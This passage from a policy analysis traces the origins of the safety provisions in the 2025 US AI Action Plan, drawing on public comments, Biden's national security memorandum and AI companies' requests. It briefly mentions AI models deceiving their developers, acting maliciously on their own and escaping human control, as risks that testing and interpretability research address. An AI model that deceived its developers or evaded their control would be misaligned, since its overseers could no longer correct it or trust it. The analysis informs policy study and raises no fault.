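| Continue DNA synthesis screening | ARI | Included, with enforcement |
| Fund a programme on explainability | FAS | Included in a similar form |
| Help companies protect models from theft | ARI | Included |
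| Set up voluntary reporting of AI incidents | ARI, FAS | Partly included, through sharing of security threats and vulnerabilities |
| Let developers report dangerous capabilities confidentially | FAS | Absent |
| Require weapons safeguards in models from government contractors | ARI | Absent |
| Introduce third-party security audits | Center for AI Policy | Absent |
| Protect whistleblowers at AI companies | ARI | Absent |
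| Protect outside safety researchers from legal action | FAS | Absent |

### The groups that claim credit

At least four of these organisations have publicly connected their own proposals with the plan, but their claims differ a good deal in strength.

The most specific claims come from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on pandemics and biological weapons. In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, Melissa Hopkins (2025) goes through the plan item by item on the centre's behalf and describes the DNA screening requirement as "one of our main recommendations for the AI Action Plan". She says the same of building national security evaluations and developing the science of measuring AI models. She claims less for other provisions. The centre had recommended data sharing among DNA suppliers, but Hopkins says this was advice for the coming revision of the government's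 screening framework. On staffing, the centre had asked for training that combined AI and biology, whereas the plan recommends recruiting leading AI researchers.

ARI's claim is broader. MacKenzie writes in *White House Releases AI Action Plan* that the plan includes several proposals ARI had shared with the administration, among them investment in biosecurity, evaluations for national security risks, capacity to respond to AI incidents, and research on interpretability and control. Yet none of the 26 recommendations in ARI's comment is about interpretability. The nearest is a request to fund AISI so that the United States can lead in the science of AI reliability. If ARI proposed interpretability research to the administration, it must have done so through another channel.

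IAPS published two lists. The first, *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, appeared in the week of the release and says the plan incorporated priorities from the institute's comment "and other research". These include a centre for sharing information on AI security threats, national security evaluations led by CAISI, better responses to AI incidents, and high-security data centres. IAPS adds that it had discussed data-centre security mostly in private and that its public report on the subject was still to come.

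In its review of the year, IAPS (2025) gave a second, shorter list, saying its recommendations were reflected in provisions on "location verification and R&D priorities". Location verification, which is part of the export controls, means checking where advanced chips are to catch smuggling. The review ends with a request for donations, so IAPS had a reason to mention its best-supported successes. It may have left out the rest to save space, but the shorter list is probably the safer guide to what IAPS was confident of.

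FAS is the most restrained of the four. Its *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (2025) says that a proposed toolbox for government AI purchases "closely mirrors" FAS's recommendation, and that items on scientific datasets and materials discovery echo its earlier proposals. It welcomes the administration's attention to interpretability and points to FAS's own roadmap, but does not say that OSTP used it. This is surprising, because FAS has one of the better textual matches. It wanted DARPA to lead a research effort with NIST and the National Science Foundation, and the plan recommends a DARPA programme in collaboration with the National Science Foundation and CAISI, which is part of NIST.

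Together, the claims by ARI, IAPS and the Center for Health Security cover all four groups of safety provisions. They also fit Ball's remark that he found some of the comments extremely useful. ARI and FAS named the agencies that should act and described what each should do, which is roughly how the plan's bullets are written.

Comments could have mattered even where Ball already agreed with them. On interpretability research, for instance, he still had to decide who would run it and what form it would take. A proposal like FAS's could have saved him that work.

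Even if every group is telling the truth, the comments may not deserve all of this credit. ARI's claim about interpretability and IAPS's private discussions about data centres suggest that some ideas reached officials through meetings or published papers. A group that influenced the plan in those ways deserves credit, but its formal comment may have added nothing. Companies made similar claims. Anthropic, for instance, said in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own comment.

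Not every safety group seems to have expected the result. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, wrote in its *AI Safety Newsletter* that the plan had a "surprisingly strong focus on AI safety". Before the release, dozens of privacy and AI safety groups had signed a rival *People's AI Action Plan*, according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. They wanted the White House to put Americans' environmental and social needs ahead of the technology industry's wishes. These reactions are weak evidence, since a group can influence a document without knowing it, but they suggest that many people in the field did not expect the comment process to succeed.

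### What most organisations wanted

For the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), Stephanie Forbes and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan compared the plan with the 755 comments from organisations, academics and governments outside Washington. They looked for the most common themes and checked which the White House had taken up.

They found three requests that the White House had clearly granted: AI education and worker training, investment in data centres and energy, and cooperation between government and the private sector. Many organisations also supported NIST and its AI Risk Management Framework, and the plan assigns NIST many tasks.

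Other parts of the plan had much less support in the comments, and Forbes and Zweifel-Keegan attribute these mainly to the administration's own priorities. Few organisations had prioritised the campaign against "woke AI". The White House also went further than commenters generally did on export controls, chip manufacturing and the military's role in AI. It added pressure on states with burdensome AI laws and a review of the Federal Trade Commission's past cases.

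The plan omits three common requests: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. IAPP sees "only slight nods" to guardrails in the plan, including research into how AI systems work and evaluation of their performance.

The comparison does not list the safety provisions among the main requests that were granted. It treats two of the most important, interpretability research and evaluation, as a small concession to organisations that had wanted more. OSTP is therefore unlikely to have included them because of general demand. If it had simply followed the most common requests, copyright would have been hard to leave out.

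The comparison doesn't rule out influence by a few good comments. Ball had no reason to treat the comments as votes, and an idea that only one organisation proposed could still have caught his attention. So the rarity of a theme doesn't prove that the administration came up with it alone. Forbes and Zweifel-Keegan can identify which parts of the plan were popular, but finding out who supplied an unpopular part would require different evidence.

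### Requests to keep what already existed

Many of the successful requests were for things the government was already doing. ARI asked the administration to "maintain and strengthen" the DNA screening framework that OSTP had published under Biden. FAS listed AISI among the existing institutions that deserved support. Even Hopkins, who makes the most detailed claims, says the screening requirement mirrors an order Trump had signed after taking office, which renewed part of Biden's Executive Order 14110. She also notes that testing frontier models resembles a task in Biden's National Security Memorandum.

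This weakens the claim that comments *supplied* these provisions. OSTP already knew about the framework ARI mentioned, because OSTP had written it. Advocates can still help by defending a programme, especially during a change of government. FAS pointed out that AISI, which some Republicans wanted to abolish, had support from industry and universities, and that a bill to give it a permanent legal basis had advanced in Congress with votes from both parties. An official who wanted to keep the institute could have used that argument with colleagues who did not.

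The comments may therefore have helped protect AISI and the screening rules without being the source of either. Such an effect would be harder to detect than borrowed wording, because the evidence for it would be a decision to keep something that already existed.

The request on explainability, by contrast, is one of the better candidates in the table for an idea that a comment helped put into the plan. FAS mentioned DARPA's earlier programme as a precedent, but that programme had ended in 2021, and FAS wanted a new and larger one. Explainability is also the subject on which Ball's own earlier views are the best alternative explanation.

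### What safety groups did not get

Safety groups argued for the refused measures in the same comments, to the same office and often on the same national security grounds as the measures the plan included, so their success depended on what they asked for.

Most of the missing measures would have placed duties on AI companies. The organisations in IFP's database had asked for compulsory testing by frontier developers or third-party auditors, and mandatory security red-teaming of advanced systems. The Center for AI Policy's proposed audits were another version of this idea. ARI wanted to require developers of the most capable models to show robust safeguards against weapons of mass destruction before they could hold government contracts. It also wanted the intelligence agencies to offer to test AI companies' defences with simulated attacks. Companies that declined would lose access to defence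 and other sensitive contracts.

These contract conditions would have needed no new regulation. The White House was willing to use contracts against what it saw as ideological bias in AI models, so it had no general objection to setting terms for its suppliers, and it chose terms that matched its own concerns.

Opposition to mandates cannot explain every refusal. ARI and FAS both asked for voluntary incident reporting. FAS wanted a national hub, perhaps at NIST, where companies and others could report harmful events in confidence, much as the aviation regulator collects reports of mishaps. The plan includes several ways of sharing information about security threats and software vulnerabilities, but no general channel for reporting dangerous behavior by AI systems. It also omits FAS's early-warning system, which would have relied on confidential reports from companies too.

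Two of the refused requests matched proposals from Ball's article in *Time*. ARI asked for whistleblower protection, and FAS's early-warning system was close to his idea that companies should disclose major new capabilities. Evidently, a request could be refused even when the drafter agreed with it. Ball's remark about the administration's "tough Overton window" fits both cases.

The accepted and rejected proposals suggest that officials chose among safety groups' ideas using the administration's own criteria. A proposal had a good chance of adoption if it gave work to an agency, served a national security purpose and required little of companies. The comments could have supplied ideas that met those criteria, and perhaps the details of particular bullets, but there is little sign that they changed the criteria.

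One would also expect this pattern if OSTP had ignored the comments completely. If the office had written its own list of national security tasks for agencies, the list would have matched the modest requests and missed the demanding ones. Selective adoption is therefore better evidence of what the administration wanted than of where its ideas came from.

### Whether governments use such comments

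Research on public comments gives some reason for doubt, although most of it concerns other kinds of decision. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, studied consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States. In the American case, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked in 2024 for comments on AI models whose weights are public. It received 326, nearly three quarters from individuals. An official said the agency had listened to concerns, but Aaronson and Moreno found no documentation of how the comments influenced its final report.

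Colombia published its final AI roadmap six days after its consultation closed and kept the draft's structure and content. Australia did somewhat better, explaining which public concerns had led it to plan a temporary group of expert advisers. Even so, Aaronson and Moreno concluded that none of the three governments had really changed policy in response to what people told them.

Their American case came from the Biden administration, so it provides little direct evidence of how OSTP worked in 2025. But it shows that an agency can ask for comments, publish all of them and still leave outsiders unable to tell whether the comments made any difference.

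A later study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), probably does include the comments on the AI Action Plan. It uses comments from 40 federal consultations related to AI, some of them from NITRD's website. Its examples of near-identical submissions are letters from artists and animators about AI companies and copyright, which closely resemble the mass of comments OSTP received. After the researchers removed duplicates and anything shorter than two pages, 2,664 comments remained.

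Tran and colleagues counted the sources cited in each comment to find out who supplies regulators with evidence. In comments of equal length, civil society organisations cited about 2.3 times as many sources as businesses, and universities about 2.4 times as many. This could have helped safety groups. They also mention a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

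But Tran and colleagues did not measure whether the evidence changed any decision. The earlier research they review is mixed. Some studies found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that businesses have more influence than others. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules and found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record they can defend in court.

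OSTP had no comparable need, because the plan was not a binding rule. The law generally requires agencies to consider the comments they receive when they make such rules. For the plan, Ball could ignore thousands of comments, or take an idea from a single one, without explaining his choice or answering those who disagreed. Findings about rulemaking may therefore underestimate how much one well-written comment could influence the plan.

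They also come from a setting where agencies leave a much better paper trail. A comment from AI 2030 (2025), an initiative promoting beneficial uses of AI, includes a notice that the government may reuse its contents in the plan "without attribution". On those terms, OSTP could have copied a recommendation directly from a comment without having to tell anyone, including the group that wrote it.

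## The case that advocates won by arguing from national security

A safety group could have influenced the plan without supplying any new ideas. OSTP already knew about DNA synthesis screening and AISI, so its officials may have needed only a reason to keep them that a Republican White House would accept. On this explanation, advocates gave them that reason by taking proposals long described as AI safety, language the administration disliked, and arguing for them as defences against China, terrorists and spies.

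This explanation depends on three claims, each with weaker evidence than the one before: officials were unwilling to adopt the measures under their old description, advocates changed the description while asking for roughly the same things, and the change affected what officials decided.

### Hostility to the word "safety"

Many Republicans distrusted AI safety well before Trump returned to office. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he promised to cancel Biden's AI order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech. According to DC Journal's *AI and the Incoming Administration*, Republican legislators equated AISI's work with censorship of conservatives. Nine days after the 2024 election, The Washington Times (2024) predicted that Trump would emphasise freedom for the technology "rather than safety".

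Vice President JD Vance gave the best-known statement of this attitude on 11 February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. He began by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). Later he said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He also argued that the most aggressive demands for regulation very often came from companies that already led the market, and that governments should ask whether the safety rules those companies wanted would benefit the public or the companies themselves.

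Vance spoke five days after OSTP invited comments on the plan and 32 days before the deadline. He said the plan would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". People still drafting comments could therefore use his speech to decide which language to avoid.

But Vance did not reject everything that safety groups wanted. In the same speech he promised to safeguard American AI and chip technologies "from theft and misuse" and to stop adversaries from attaining AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), an opinion article for the conservative Daily Signal, also quotes his assurance that not all concerns about safety "go out the window". He objected to regulation and to a way of talking that he associated with it, but showed no objection to guarding models or keeping dangerous capabilities from enemies.

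The White House almost completely avoided the old vocabulary of AI safety. The administration had already dropped "safety" from AISI's name. In the plan's three pillars, which AGORA reproduces, "safety" occurs once, in "safety-critical", and "catastrophic" and "existential" never occur, while "national security" occurs more than a dozen times. The only passage about a model's "alignment" concerns whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points.

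### How advocates changed their arguments

Some advocates began adapting their arguments before the election. In *Making a conservative case for alignment*, members of AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research, described "actively pitching" new arguments to Republican lawmakers for months in case Trump won. They considered this work neglected. Earlier that year they had surveyed alignment researchers and members of the effective altruism movement, which has funded much of AI safety, and fewer than 2% had identified as conservative.

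Others gave similar advice after the election. *Aligning AI Safety Projects with a Republican Administration*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that national security, closely followed by economic interests, would dominate any regulation of AI for the next four years. It said safety projects would therefore need to change their "strategy and framing".

Within months of the 2024 election, the Center for AI Policy was justifying its demands for regulation on national security grounds. Two days after the vote, its *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* (2024) predicted that Trump would radically scale back efforts to define best practices for the industry and concentrate on competing with China. By March 2025 the center was presenting the third-party audits it wanted as a national security measure. It also wanted a clear definition of frontier AI so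 that national security regulations would cover the riskiest models, according to a survey of the comments by the legal publication Just Security. It also proposed a preparedness programme in which AI developers would have to respond to simulated drone and cyber attacks.

ARI put nine of its 26 recommendations under the heading "National Security". Much of the evidence for them came from earlier writing about catastrophic risk and regulation. ARI cited Anthropic's "The case for targeted regulation", from October 2024, to support the claim that AI might soon help people design cyberattacks or make pathogens. It cited a letter by two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, about the Californian safety bill SB 1047 to show that AI companies' defences were "woefully inadequate".

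The dangers cited were the same in both years, but the proposed remedies differed. Anthropic had argued for regulation, and the letter was about a regulatory bill. ARI used the same facts mainly to ask for a stronger AISI and for help from the intelligence agencies, although it also wanted conditions in government contracts. So besides giving a new reason, ARI had chosen requests that a deregulating administration might grant.

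Its heading came from Trump's January order, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Any organisation replying to that order had a good reason to use the same language, whatever it had said the year before.

Dean Ball's writing provides the clearest example of the same request justified in two ways. His November 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional treated interpretability research as part of the study of catastrophic risk. The plan he drafted recommends this research because it would help the military use AI. Ball was not working for a safety group when he wrote either document. If anyone recast the proposal in national security terms, it may well have been the official who wrote the recommendation.

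### The reasons in the plan

The White House did not justify every safety item in the same way.

| Provisions | Reason the White House gives | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, control and robustness research | Unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake | A system that fails in use |
| Evaluation guidelines, science, meetings, testbeds and consortium | Evaluations measure reliability and performance in regulated industries | Unreliable products |
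| Testing frontier models for national security risks | American models preview what adversaries will soon have | Cyberattacks, weapons and security flaws |
| DNA synthesis screening | AI could open new ways to make pathogens | Malicious customers |
| Helping developers protect their AI | American companies, talent and intellectual property face security risks | Hackers and insiders |
| Standards for high-security data centres | The government will probably use AI with its most sensitive data | Hostile states |
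| AI in incident response | Systems may fail and disrupt critical services | Breakdown of infrastructure |

National security dominates Pillar III, where the White House put frontier testing and biosecurity. The five evaluation provisions in Pillar I, which covers innovation, are justified mainly by reliability and commercial use, a case that didn't require mentioning China or terrorists.

The plan's case for interpretability research does appeal to defence, but it treats the opacity of models mostly as an obstacle to adoption. The White House shares safety researchers' premise that even experts often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. A safety researcher might conclude that developers should deploy such systems more slowly, whereas the White House concludes that the government should fund research so that it can use them "to their fullest potential". Americans for Responsible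 Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump’s AI Plan*, by Brandie Nonnecke, goes further than the plan and calls opacity "a serious national security risk".

If American frontier models matter because they show what adversaries will possess next, then testing them is a form of intelligence gathering. Officials can learn which attacks to prepare for without restricting the models. This may be one reason the plan does not specify what should follow a worrying result. That omission would be much harder to defend if the purpose of testing were to protect people from the models themselves.

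The plan's recommendation on data centres is mainly meant to keep government data secret. A safety group might worry more about someone stealing a model and using it without its safeguards. Both concerns support stronger security, but Ball told Statecraft that the recommendation covers only centres under contract to the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department. Most frontier models are trained elsewhere, so the reason for the standards affects which data centres they protect.

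### Ball's view of the two parties

Ball has a different explanation for why a Republican administration might take these subjects seriously. He thinks Republicans are naturally receptive to worries about control and catastrophe because of how their party works. He told Statecraft that Democrats may agree that a catastrophic risk is a problem for humanity, but to win their party's support an advocate must explain why it matters to teachers' unions, civil liberties groups and other constituencies. In his view, Republicans have interest groups too but respond to large, simple goals such as American dominance or human flourishing.

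Ball also sees a similarity between the concerns of AI safety advocates and the questions Republicans had asked about social media companies. Much of what worries the advocates is the values of AI systems and whether humans can keep control of them. Ball said he had seen prominent Republicans think about AI in this way, though he warned that they might make the mistake of just repeating the old battles over social media. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that people who fear AI catastrophe are "more at home on the political right". He said progressive critics of AI dislike the technology industry too much to believe that it is about to build anything important.

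If Ball is right, advocates had less need to argue from national security. They could have told Republicans openly that humans might lose control of AI, provided they kept the subject separate from the progressive causes Biden's officials had tied it to. The obstacle would have been AI safety's association with those causes, and a new label would have helped mainly by showing that the association had ended.

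Other people who knew the party well were less hopeful. In December 2024 Timothy B. Lee and Ball interviewed Jon Askonas, who is well connected among Washington conservatives, and Askonas predicted that existential risk would not be a priority. Ball's later remark about the administration's "tough Overton window" also fits poorly with his account of a receptive party. Both could be true if individual Republicans shared these worries but were not yet ready to put them in an official document. The plan's text is consistent with that, since the White House funds research on control but does not say that humans might lose control.

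### Whether the new arguments changed the outcome

Biden had already given national security reasons for these measures in Executive Order 14110 and his 2024 memorandum on national security. Advocates who argued this way in 2025 were largely repeating the government's own case for its existing programmes, with less about equity and workers' rights. Trump's January order then made national security one of the plan's stated purposes, so a drafter would not have needed advocates to suggest the argument.

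Some of the content also had support in Congress. The House Science Committee (2026) notes that many of the 89 recommendations in an earlier House report on AI agree with the plan, including one to advance AI evaluations. AISI may not have been at risk, either. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged in December, before anyone had written a comment for the plan, that the institute's position appeared secure. That was a minority view among the forecasts quoted here, and the Center for AI Policy expected large cuts to related work, but Carnegie's view weakens the assumption that AISI would have disappeared without a new argument.

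A national security argument was clearly not enough to get a measure adopted. ARI's nine national security recommendations provide a rough test, because ARI put them all under the same heading and sent them to the same office. Four have a reasonably close counterpart in the plan: a role for AISI, DNA synthesis screening, protection of critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks, and help for companies in securing their models. Of the five that don't, two were the proposals on weapons safeguards and simulated attacks, which ARI had tied to government contracts. In the other three, ARI asked the administration to support a bill extending export controls to cloud computing, to press cloud providers to check their customers' identities, and to keep Biden's rule on which countries could buy advanced chips.

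The national security argument was also so common that it cannot explain why some requests succeeded and others failed. Anthropic, Google and the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, all stressed the national security implications of frontier models, according to Just Security. OpenAI described its right to train on copyrighted material as "a matter of national security", but the plan includes nothing on that subject. Advocates may still have needed to make the argument to be heard.

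Commenters also defended AISI on other grounds. OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it as part of a single "front door" through which companies could deal with the federal government. The Center for Data Innovation warned that without federal standards, states would write conflicting rules. This argument appealed to the White House's dislike of state regulation. If comments did save the institute, arguments about business convenience may have been the ones that worked.

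Ball's choices suggest that he weighed security arguments against other concerns. He told Statecraft that Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress had favoured building data centres on federal land because the government could then require cybersecurity guarantees in the leases. Ball agreed that the security issue was real but disliked the idea because the government could later write whatever it wanted into a lease. The plan offers federal land for data centres without requiring AI companies to protect their models in return.

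The advocates' new language may still have helped. AE Studio met with lawmakers before the election, and arguments heard then could have reached future officials by routes that left no public record. A familiar reason can also help officials pursue something they already want. Ball advised policy entrepreneurs to look for unusual combinations of groups that could support the same measure, and a DNA screening rule that appeals to both pandemic experts and border hawks is a good example. But the security argument would then have been useful to people inside the government as well as outside it, and the plan's wording doesn't show who used it first.

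### What the new arguments left out

Loss of control over AI systems is hard to present as a threat from an enemy. When a model deceives the company that built it, there may be no attacker to stop, as there is when a terrorist uses a model to design a pathogen. The White House wants CAISI to look for "malicious behavior" only in AI systems made by adversaries.

Advocates had already made some of this concession. ARI wrote in its introduction that the United States must ensure powerful systems "stay under human control", but none of its nine national security recommendations deals specifically with that problem. Its focus on biology and cyberattacks may have been a sincere judgement about timing, but it also matched what the administration was prepared to discuss.

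Delay also became harder to defend. The plan's introduction, which the Center for a New American Security reprints with its researchers' comments in *Noteworthy* (2025), describes "a race to achieve global dominance". If the main danger is that a rival gets ahead, holding back an American model is also dangerous. An advocate who has justified testing as a way to stay ahead of China then has a weak case for asking a company to stop when a test goes badly.

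Harms inside the United States also received less attention. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, asked OSTP to treat privacy violations and discrimination as safety problems and to create independent oversight of AI in national security agencies. Advocates who argued from national security presented those agencies as protectors, which left little room for concern that the agencies might misuse AI themselves. The plan gives the agencies many tasks but does not assign an outside body to oversee them.

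People who think the substance changed along with the words can therefore make a strong case. On their view, advocates got only the parts of the old safety agenda that involve a foreign or criminal enemy, but not the parts most likely to restrain American companies or the government. Nonnecke's comparison of the plan's evaluations to drug approvals illustrates the missing restraint, because the Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market, while CAISI has no such power over a model.

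The usual defence is that the sponsor's motive doesn't change the practical work. An experiment to test whether a chatbot helps someone make a pathogen is the same whether its sponsor fears China or the chatbot's developer. The argument is most convincing for interpretability, since a method that makes a military system more predictable could also help researchers detect deception in a commercial one. It is less convincing for evaluation, where the sponsor's reasons determine which dangers officials test for and what they do about the results.

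## The case that agencies and AI companies would have produced them anyway

When Trump returned to office, federal agencies already had instructions to test frontier models and help protect them, and several of the largest AI companies wanted that work to continue. So the safety items could have reached the plan without the involvement of safety groups, and perhaps without a drafter who shared their concerns.

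Nobody seems to have argued this case in full, but one can reconstruct it from official documents, the companies' comments, and two forecasts from early 2025 about which of Biden's policies would survive.

### The October 2024 memorandum

The most detailed existing instructions were in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM; Biden, 2024), which Biden signed on 24 October 2024, twelve days before the election. In *The National Security Memo on AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Shaw (2025) counted more than 80 compulsory assignments to agencies. The NSM made AISI the government's main point of contact with AI developers and directed it to lead voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models before release.

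AISI would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously on its own, or automate the building of other models with these abilities. The Energy Department would lead on nuclear risks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, would run classified tests of how well models could assist cyberattacks. The table gives the main tasks, with due dates counted from the day Biden signed.

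| Body | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Council staff, Director of National Intelligence | Recommend changes to intelligence priorities so that agencies detect more foreign threats to American AI | 22 January 2025 |
| NSA | Develop classified testing for cyber threats | 21 February 2025 |
| Energy | Develop testing for nuclear and radiological threats | 21 February 2025 |
| AISI | Test at least two frontier models before release, if developers cooperate | 22 April 2025 |
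| AISI | Publish guidance for developers on testing models and managing risks | 22 April 2025 |
| Director of National Intelligence, with Defense and others | List the likeliest ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise the AI supply chain | 22 April 2025 |
| Energy, Homeland Security and AISI, consulting Defense | Plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats | 22 May 2025 |
| Energy | Start a pilot project able to run those tests | 21 July 2025 |
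| AISI | Send the president a first annual report on its findings | 21 July 2025 |

Biden made it government policy to defend American AI from foreign spies and to help companies do so where necessary. The committee that reviews foreign investments would consider whether a deal exposed training methods or "critical technical artifacts", meaning things, such as model weights, that would make a powerful system much cheaper to recreate. Eight agencies, including Defense, Energy and the NSA, would prioritize research on AI safety, which could include interpretability, and on AI security and robustness.

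Some of this work had begun before Biden signed. AISI had already agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release, according to FedScoop. A Department of Energy press release from the day after he signed, *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), describes the department and its nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, as already leading work to understand and reduce AI risks.

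### What became of the memorandum

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day but left the NSM in place. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* argued that his January order would require officials to re-evaluate the NSM, because Biden's order had called for that memorandum. In early April, the law firm WilmerHale's *Assessing Throughlines in the Trump Administration's AI Regulatory Approach* (2025) noted that Trump had still not rescinded the NSM and suggested there might be "more continuity than some expect".

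The NSM was therefore formally in force the whole time OSTP was drafting the plan. Three of its deadlines fell on 22 April, while Ball was writing his first draft, and two more fell two days before the plan's release. When AISI officials received his bullets on testing frontier models, they already had presidential instructions to do much the same thing.

Trump replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the Defense Department (by then renamed the Department of War), the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced American AI. These may include sharing threat intelligence, joint red-teaming and help with vetting staff. Agencies must also prioritize research that makes AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.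 NSPM-11 gives no task to the Commerce Department or CAISI, however, so Biden's instructions to the institute lapsed without a direct replacement in the new memorandum.

Agencies can also neglect a memorandum that is still in force. Shaw pointed out that Trump could informally tell them to stop carrying out parts of it before issuing anything in writing. The memorandum remained in force until 2026, so agencies had a mandate for this work in 2025, but that doesn't show how much of it they did.

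### The argument from continuity

Shaw thought most of the testing provisions might survive because they placed no obligations on companies and concerned national security, where policy has traditionally changed less between administrations. Trump's first administration had also shown some interest in the subject. In 2019 he ordered NIST to plan federal help with technical standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI, and a 2020 order set similar principles for the government's own use of AI. But Shaw warned that Trump might repeal the whole memorandum if supporters of deregulation won the argument.

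The plan's limits also favoured work that agencies were already doing. OSTP could recommend only what agencies could do under existing powers, and Ball told Frazier and colleagues that the plan did not explicitly call for moving money within agencies' budgets. A drafter with about two weeks for the first draft had good reason to choose tasks that agencies already had the staff and instructions to do. AISI could expand its testing by building on its existing agreements, but a new office would have needed money that the plan could not provide.

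Competition for space probably also favored ideas that agencies wanted. Ball said OSTP had turned down a lot of great ideas from the public comments to keep the plan short and focused. An idea that an agency wanted had someone to defend it during clearance, but most outside proposals did not.

The most direct evidence is Ball's remark to Frazier and colleagues that agencies' own interest had made some items that looked difficult easy to agree on. He gave no examples, so he may not have been thinking of the safety items. He was also explaining why agreement came easily rather than where the ideas originated, and an agency can welcome an item it did not propose. Still, an agency that cared strongly about an item would probably have asked for it if Ball had left it out, and that is enough for the continuity argument.

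Ball also expected officials to devise further actions of their own to serve the plan's goals, so some of the safety work might have gone ahead even if the plan had not mentioned it. If a safety group got an existing programme listed in the plan, that may not have changed what the agency did.

### What the companies asked for

The table compares what four large AI companies asked for in the March 2025 comments. For Microsoft, it uses the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response AI Action Plan RFI* (2025), the comment of a non-profit whose members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The rows for OpenAI and Google use Just Security's selections from longer comments, so a dash does not mean the company made no request.

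| Company | Government testing | Security | Biosecurity | Interpretability and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keep AISI; have NIST develop national security evaluations with developers | NIST standards for the computing clusters that train and run AI; channels for sharing threat intelligence | Government ability to assess models for biological weapons risk | A study of how to control and secure highly agentic models |
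| OpenAI | A voluntary partnership with one point of contact, perhaps a redesigned AISI | — | — | — |
| Google | Joint work with AI companies and intelligence agencies to evaluate threats | The same joint work, covering espionage | The same joint work, covering biological weapons | — |
| Microsoft (through the Forum) | Continued investment in the science of testing advanced capabilities | Continued investment in the science of AI security | — | — |

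Anthropic's requests are by far the most specific. In its comment of 6 March, Anthropic (2025) said that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development. It had found this in its own tests and confirmed it in voluntary exercises with the American and British AI institutes. It also reported that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was clearly malicious. Anthropic therefore argued that the government needed to be able to test any powerful model quickly, whether foreign or domestic.

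Anthropic linked the security of AI companies to export controls, since a rival that stole one frontier model would gain the benefit of chips it was not allowed to buy. The company also openly encouraged the new administration to build on Biden's National Security Memorandum by using its procurement directives.

The comments offer much less support for the other two groups of provisions. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, summarises the submission under six priorities: testing, export controls, laboratory security, energy, government adoption of AI and economic monitoring. Neither DNA synthesis screening nor interpretability research is among them. BSA (2025), a software trade association, asked for a "dedicated technical initiative to advance AI science", which is too general to explain a DARPA programme on interpretability.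 A company might have welcomed either measure without having caused it.

### Why companies wanted a federal partner

Companies had practical reasons to want government help with testing. They cannot easily judge whether a model reveals something useful about nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. When Microsoft agreed in 2026 to give the government models for testing, its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that such tests depend on expertise "uniquely held" by institutions such as CAISI and the agencies they work with, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

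A single federal partner would also save companies trouble. Biden's memorandum had given testing tasks to AISI, the NSA and the Energy Department, with a supporting role for Homeland Security. In a proposal quoted by Just Security, OpenAI suggested that one office coordinate expertise from the whole government, so that a developer would not have to approach each agency separately.

Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, also wanted federal law to override state AI laws. Google proposed a national framework for frontier models focused on national security. Companies can more easily argue that states should not regulate AI themselves if a federal institute already tests for the most serious dangers. WilmerHale reported that some companies had called for the government to preserve AISI in their comment letters, and suggested that the administration might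 keep some central functions because common expectations about safety and testing would make innovation easier.

These motives explain support for voluntary testing better than support for binding rules. Google opposed compulsory disclosures that could reveal trade secrets or details of a model's design, and the Business Roundtable warned against burdensome reporting. But Anthropic wanted the government to require testing if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical national security risks. After the plan's release, it still considered transparency standards for AI development a crucial next step. The plan is closer to Google's position on duties for developers, although Trump's January order had already made new duties unlikely.

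Support from large AI companies may have been a disadvantage. Ball told Frazier and colleagues that many people on the right distrusted these companies, partly because they believed that technology companies had worked against Trump in his first term. Vance had warned in Paris that established firms might ask for safety rules that served their own interests. Ball himself dismissed as "complete insanity" the idea that a developer should get federal pre-emption and protection from lawsuits merely for publishing documents about its model and its work on biological risk. He said this as he left the White House, but it suggests that he judged companies' proposals on their merits as the plan's lead drafter.

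### Mandates that did not carry over

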